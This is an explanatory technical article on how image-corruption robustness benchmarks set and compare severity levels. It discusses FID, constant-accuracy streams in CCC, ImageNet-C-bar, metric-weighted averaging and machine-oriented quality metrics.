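The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two whole sets of images. Software runs every image through Inception, a trained classifier, and summarizes each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its features. The distance is

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

One benchmark for networks that steer a car from camera images used FID to help choose its severity levels. Its developers tried ten strengths each of blur, noise and lens distortion, and ten in each direction for each of six colour channels. At each strength, they measured the FID from the clean images and the accuracy of a steering network trained only on clean images. They kept the weakest and strongest settings and chose three in between so that the smallest gap between neighbouring levels was as large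 as possible. The size of a gap was the change in accuracy plus the change in FID, scaled by the largest FID. This puts more levels where the network's performance falls quickly.

The procedure spaces severity levels within each corruption type but doesn't match them across types. At level 3, the steering network is 86.1% accurate under blur, 81.4% under noise and 57.7% under lens distortion. The developers also compared types at equal FID and found that darkening and lightening the same colour channel affected accuracy differently.

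FID has a more basic problem as a severity scale, because it ignores which corrupted image came from which original. Shuffling the photographs in a set would give an FID of 0, although few of them would still match their labels. FID also gives one number for a whole set, so it can't meet condition (c), which requires equal scores to mean equal recognizability for each photograph.

### Equal accuracy for ResNet-50

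*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) holds a classifier's accuracy constant instead. The paper studies models that keep adapting to incoming images. The usual test joins ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types at severity level 5 into one long stream, so accuracy jumps whenever the corruption changes, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has deteriorated or the images have become harder.

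Their benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), applies two corruptions to each image and gradually exchanges one for the other:

1. They interpolated ImageNet-C's parameters to get severities from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25.
2. For each pair of corruption types and each combination of severities, they corrupted 5,000 validation photographs and measured the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50. With 210 ordered pairs and 441 combinations for each, this took more than 463 million images.
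3. They set a target accuracy of 34% for the easy version, 17% for the medium one and 2% for the hard one.
4. To move from one corruption to the next, they either weakened the first or strengthened the second by one step, whichever kept the accuracy closer to the target.

The calibration worked well for the network they used. On the finished benchmark, ResNet-50 without adaptation averages 34.1%, 17.3% and 1.5%.

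Constant difficulty makes failures easier to interpret. ETA, one of the self-adjusting methods, reaches 43.8% accuracy on the joined ImageNet-C stream but only 1.1% on the medium version of CCC, where a network that never adapts reaches 17.3%. Because CCC keeps difficulty constant, a run of unusually hard corruptions can't explain this failure. CCC is also ten times as long and changes more smoothly, so constant difficulty isn't the only reason the failure showed up there. *RDumb++* (2026) still uses the medium version, testing adaptation methods on nine streams of a million images each.

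The equal difficulty is guaranteed only for ResNet-50. A vision transformer gets 42.0% accuracy on the medium version, and the nine networks compared range from 12.2% to 47.8% before adapting. Press and colleagues report that the accuracy of non-adapting vision transformers also stays stable over the stream, which suggests the calibration partly carries over to them.

Corruptions matched on network accuracy may still differ in difficulty for people. In the human experiments with VIF, networks trailed people most under blur, so at a fixed network accuracy people would probably name more of the blurred objects than the noisy ones.

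### Equal average error

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) suspected that some training methods do well on ImageNet-C because the altered images used in training happen to resemble its corruptions. To test this, they built a second suite of unfamiliar corruptions, ImageNet-C-bar, and matched it to ImageNet-C only in average error.

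They chose the corruption types by dissimilarity. They represented each corruption $t$ by the average change it causes in a classifier's last hidden layer,

$$f(t) = \text{average over images } x \text{ of } \left[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\right]$$

where $\hat f(x)$ is the list of feature values for image $x$. The distance between two such averages shows how differently two corruptions affect the classifier. Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions at ten strengths each and assembled many candidate suites with about the same average error as ImageNet-C. They kept the ten types that added most to the distance from ImageNet-C, including checkerboards, sparkles and concentric sine waves.

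Distance in this space measures how much a corruption differs from ImageNet-C's, not how badly it damages the picture. A separate rule sets five severities for each type so that a network with ordinary training makes as many errors on average as it does on ImageNet-C. ResNet-50 gets 57.7% of the new images wrong and 58.1% of ImageNet-C's. But the new types vary widely in difficulty, with error rates from 32.4% on sparkles to 84.7% on sine waves.

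All seven special training methods had higher error rates on the new suite. Patch Gaussian, which adds squares of noise to training images, rose from 49.3% to 56.6%. AutoAugment, which applies a learned mixture of image changes, rose only from 55.0% to 55.7%, so their ranking reversed. Since the ordinary network had about the same average error on both suites, the increases are better evidence of poor generalization than of a harder test. As a further check, five strong networks that don't rely mainly on altered training images showed no consistent increase.

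Even with equal average error, the ranking depends on which corruption types are in the suite. Without checkerboards and one kind of noise, Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment would have error rates of 57.2% and 57.3%, almost the same as the ordinary network's 57.4%.

### Averaging over the metric

ImageNet-C's plain average weights the five severity levels equally, however far apart they are. A researcher can instead weight the existing results so that equal intervals on an image quality metric count equally. To do this, the researcher needs the metric's score at each level but no new images.

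Let $q_1,\dots,q_5$ be the scores and $a_1,\dots,a_5$ a model's accuracies. Joining the five points with straight lines and averaging the height of the line gives the trapezoid mean:

$$\bar a = \frac{1}{q_5-q_1}\sum_{i=1}^{4}(q_{i+1}-q_i)\,\frac{a_i+a_{i+1}}{2}$$

The next table applies this to defocus blur, using the LPIPS averages from COCO-Degradation and invented accuracies for two models.

| Level | LPIPS | Weight in the trapezoid mean | Model A (invented) | Model B (invented) |
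|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.276 | 12.4% | 72% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.340 | 29.5% | 62% | 55% |
| 3 | 0.428 | 28.9% | 45% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.489 | 20.5% | 28% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.534 | 8.7% | 18% | 30% |
| Plain mean | | | 45.0% | 45.6% |
| Trapezoid mean over LPIPS | | | 47.5% | 47.1% |

Model A does better under light blur and model B under heavy blur. B has the better plain mean. The heavier blur levels are closer together in LPIPS, so they count for less when equal LPIPS distances get equal weight, and A has the better reweighted mean.

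The trapezoid rule always gives the two end levels less weight, but that doesn't cause the reversal here. If the five levels were evenly spaced, B would still win, by 45.8 to 45.0.

The result depends on the range of the metric. A fair combination of defocus blur and Gaussian noise averages both over the metric values that both reach. On COCO, the lightest noise has an LPIPS of 0.329, so the shared range runs from 0.329 to 0.534. B scores higher again over that range, at 44.4 against 42.2, because it excludes most of the light blur, where A is strongest.

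Even a change of units can reverse the ranking. Matching by PSNR and matching by mean squared error give the same settings, but the logarithm in PSNR changes the distances between levels, and so changes the averages. For the same blur, A scores 48.0 and B scores 47.4 when averaged over PSNR, but A scores 44.1 and B scores 45.3 when averaged over squared error. Anyone who reweights a benchmark therefore has to justify the spacing of the scale as well as its order.

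The area under the human and model curves in the VIF benchmark is the same kind of average, but the benchmark uses new images generated to cover almost the whole scale. Reweighting old results can't fill gaps in the scale. Reweighting also uses one average score per level, which hides the spread between photographs, and it requires a score that rises with the level. LPIPS doesn't meet that requirement for elastic transformation.

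For models as close as A and B, the choice of mean matters less than the severity a user expects. Their curves cross just before level 3, so A is the better choice for slight focus errors and B for severe ones.

### Metrics of usefulness to machines

To predict how well networks will do, a researcher can measure how useful an image is to a machine instead of how good it looks to people. Drenkow and Unberath (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness*, first tested four existing no-reference quality metrics on ImageNet-C. These metrics score a picture without comparing it to the original, so the results don't apply directly to PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS.

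Across ImageNet-C's 75 combinations of corruption type and level, the average score predicted the accuracy of three classifiers poorly. For ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, the rank correlations between score and accuracy ranged from 0.13 to 0.38.

Drenkow and Unberath explain this with a causal diagram in which the image influences both the quality score and the network's answer. Once the image is fixed, knowing one gives no further information about the other, unless both depend on shared features. This is true, but a common cause can make two results rise and fall together, so the diagram alone doesn't predict a weak correlation. The measurements are more convincing evidence of one.

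Their own metric uses CLIP to find which of ImageNet's 1,000 class names best fits the picture, and takes CLIP's confidence as the quality score. This doesn't require the correct label or training on the dataset. With the best of three variants, the rank correlation with accuracy rises to between 0.94 and 0.96 for the three classifiers.

The metric is much weaker on single images. Drenkow and Unberath measured how well a score separates images that a network classifies correctly from those it misclassifies, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The variant with the best correlations scored 0.60 for two of the classifiers and 0.37, worse than guessing, for the third. Another variant reached 0.67 to 0.69 but had lower correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82. The metric can rank the 75 conditions by average difficulty, but it would be a poor basis for tuning each photograph's corruption separately.

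*Image Quality Assessment for Machines* (Wang, Zhang and Lin, 2025) tested full-reference metrics on a larger scale. It used 5,000 photographs each from ImageNet and COCO and applied ten corruption types at five levels. The level was set separately for the main object and the background, which gave 250 versions of every photograph and 2.5 million images in total. The quality labels come from 75 networks: 40 classifiers, 20 object detectors and 15 that outline objects. An image gets a high score if the networks' predictions are correct and match their predictions on the original. More accurate networks have more weight in the score.

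The table shows rank correlations with these labels. In the uniform columns, object and background have the same level of damage, as in ImageNet-C. Wang and colleagues trained the new metric, RA-MIQA, for this purpose, and it uses only the corrupted image as input.

| Metric | Classification, all images | Classification, uniform damage | Detection, uniform damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
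| SSIM | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| LPIPS | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| DISTS | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| RA-MIQA | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

Wang and colleagues repeatedly split the classifiers into two groups and made separate labels from each. The two sets of labels had an average rank correlation of 0.91, so random disagreement between networks doesn't explain the low figures for the older metrics.

The comparison favours RA-MIQA, though, because it was trained on four fifths of the photographs, with the same corruptions and labels from the same networks, and the older metrics were not. The correlations also pool different photographs, and a full-reference metric can't reflect that some objects are hard to classify even in a clean picture. The low correlations are therefore weaker evidence against using LPIPS to compare two corruptions of the *same* photograph.

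The images with uneven damage show a weakness of whole-image scores. One image with light damage to the background and the heaviest damage to the object has an SSIM of 0.81, but the networks' performance score on it is 0.05. Another, with moderate damage everywhere, has an SSIM of 0.32 and a performance score of 0.98. SSIM ranks the two in the wrong order for a classifier, and quite possibly for a person too.

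Usefulness also depends on the machine's task. When Wang and colleagues trained RA-MIQA on labels from detectors, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with labels from networks that outline objects, but only 0.46 with labels from classifiers. A suite whose images are equally useful to detectors would probably be uneven for classifiers.

### What to hold equal

Matching by classifier error suits experiments in which differences in difficulty would otherwise confound the result, as in CCC and ImageNet-C-bar. The builder can check directly that the chosen network has the same error rate under two conditions, which no image metric can guarantee.

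A benchmark tuned this way can no longer show where that network falls short of people. Suppose the builder chose the settings so that ResNet-50 names half the objects under both blur and noise. If people name 90% of the blurred objects and 70% of the noisy ones, the network trails them by 40 points on blur and 20 on noise, even though its own scores on the two are equal. Tuning to the average error of 40 classifiers would still hide any weaknesses that all 40 share.

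Image similarity is the better choice for comparing networks with people, or for keeping a suite in use as networks change. PSNR, SSIM and VIF also avoid the circularity of LPIPS and FID. However, images with equal similarity scores may not be equally recognizable, as the car experiment showed for VIF. A network's lower accuracy on one corruption type may therefore mean only that the type is harder for everyone. Collecting human answers on the same images would resolve this, but would be much more expensive.

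It takes less work to keep the native levels and print metric values beside them, as COCO-Degradation does. Results stay comparable with those published since 2019, and readers can see that level 3 of fog and level 3 of noise are different amounts of change. They can also apply their own weights or restrict a comparison to a shared range of metric values. Printing at least two metrics that disagree, such as PSNR and LPIPS, would help, because readers who see only one may treat equal values as equal severity.

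The averages should come with a measure of spread, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles. Better still, the builder could release every image's score and the code that computed it. Other researchers could then sort the images by score and plot each network's accuracy against it, without relying on five preset levels.
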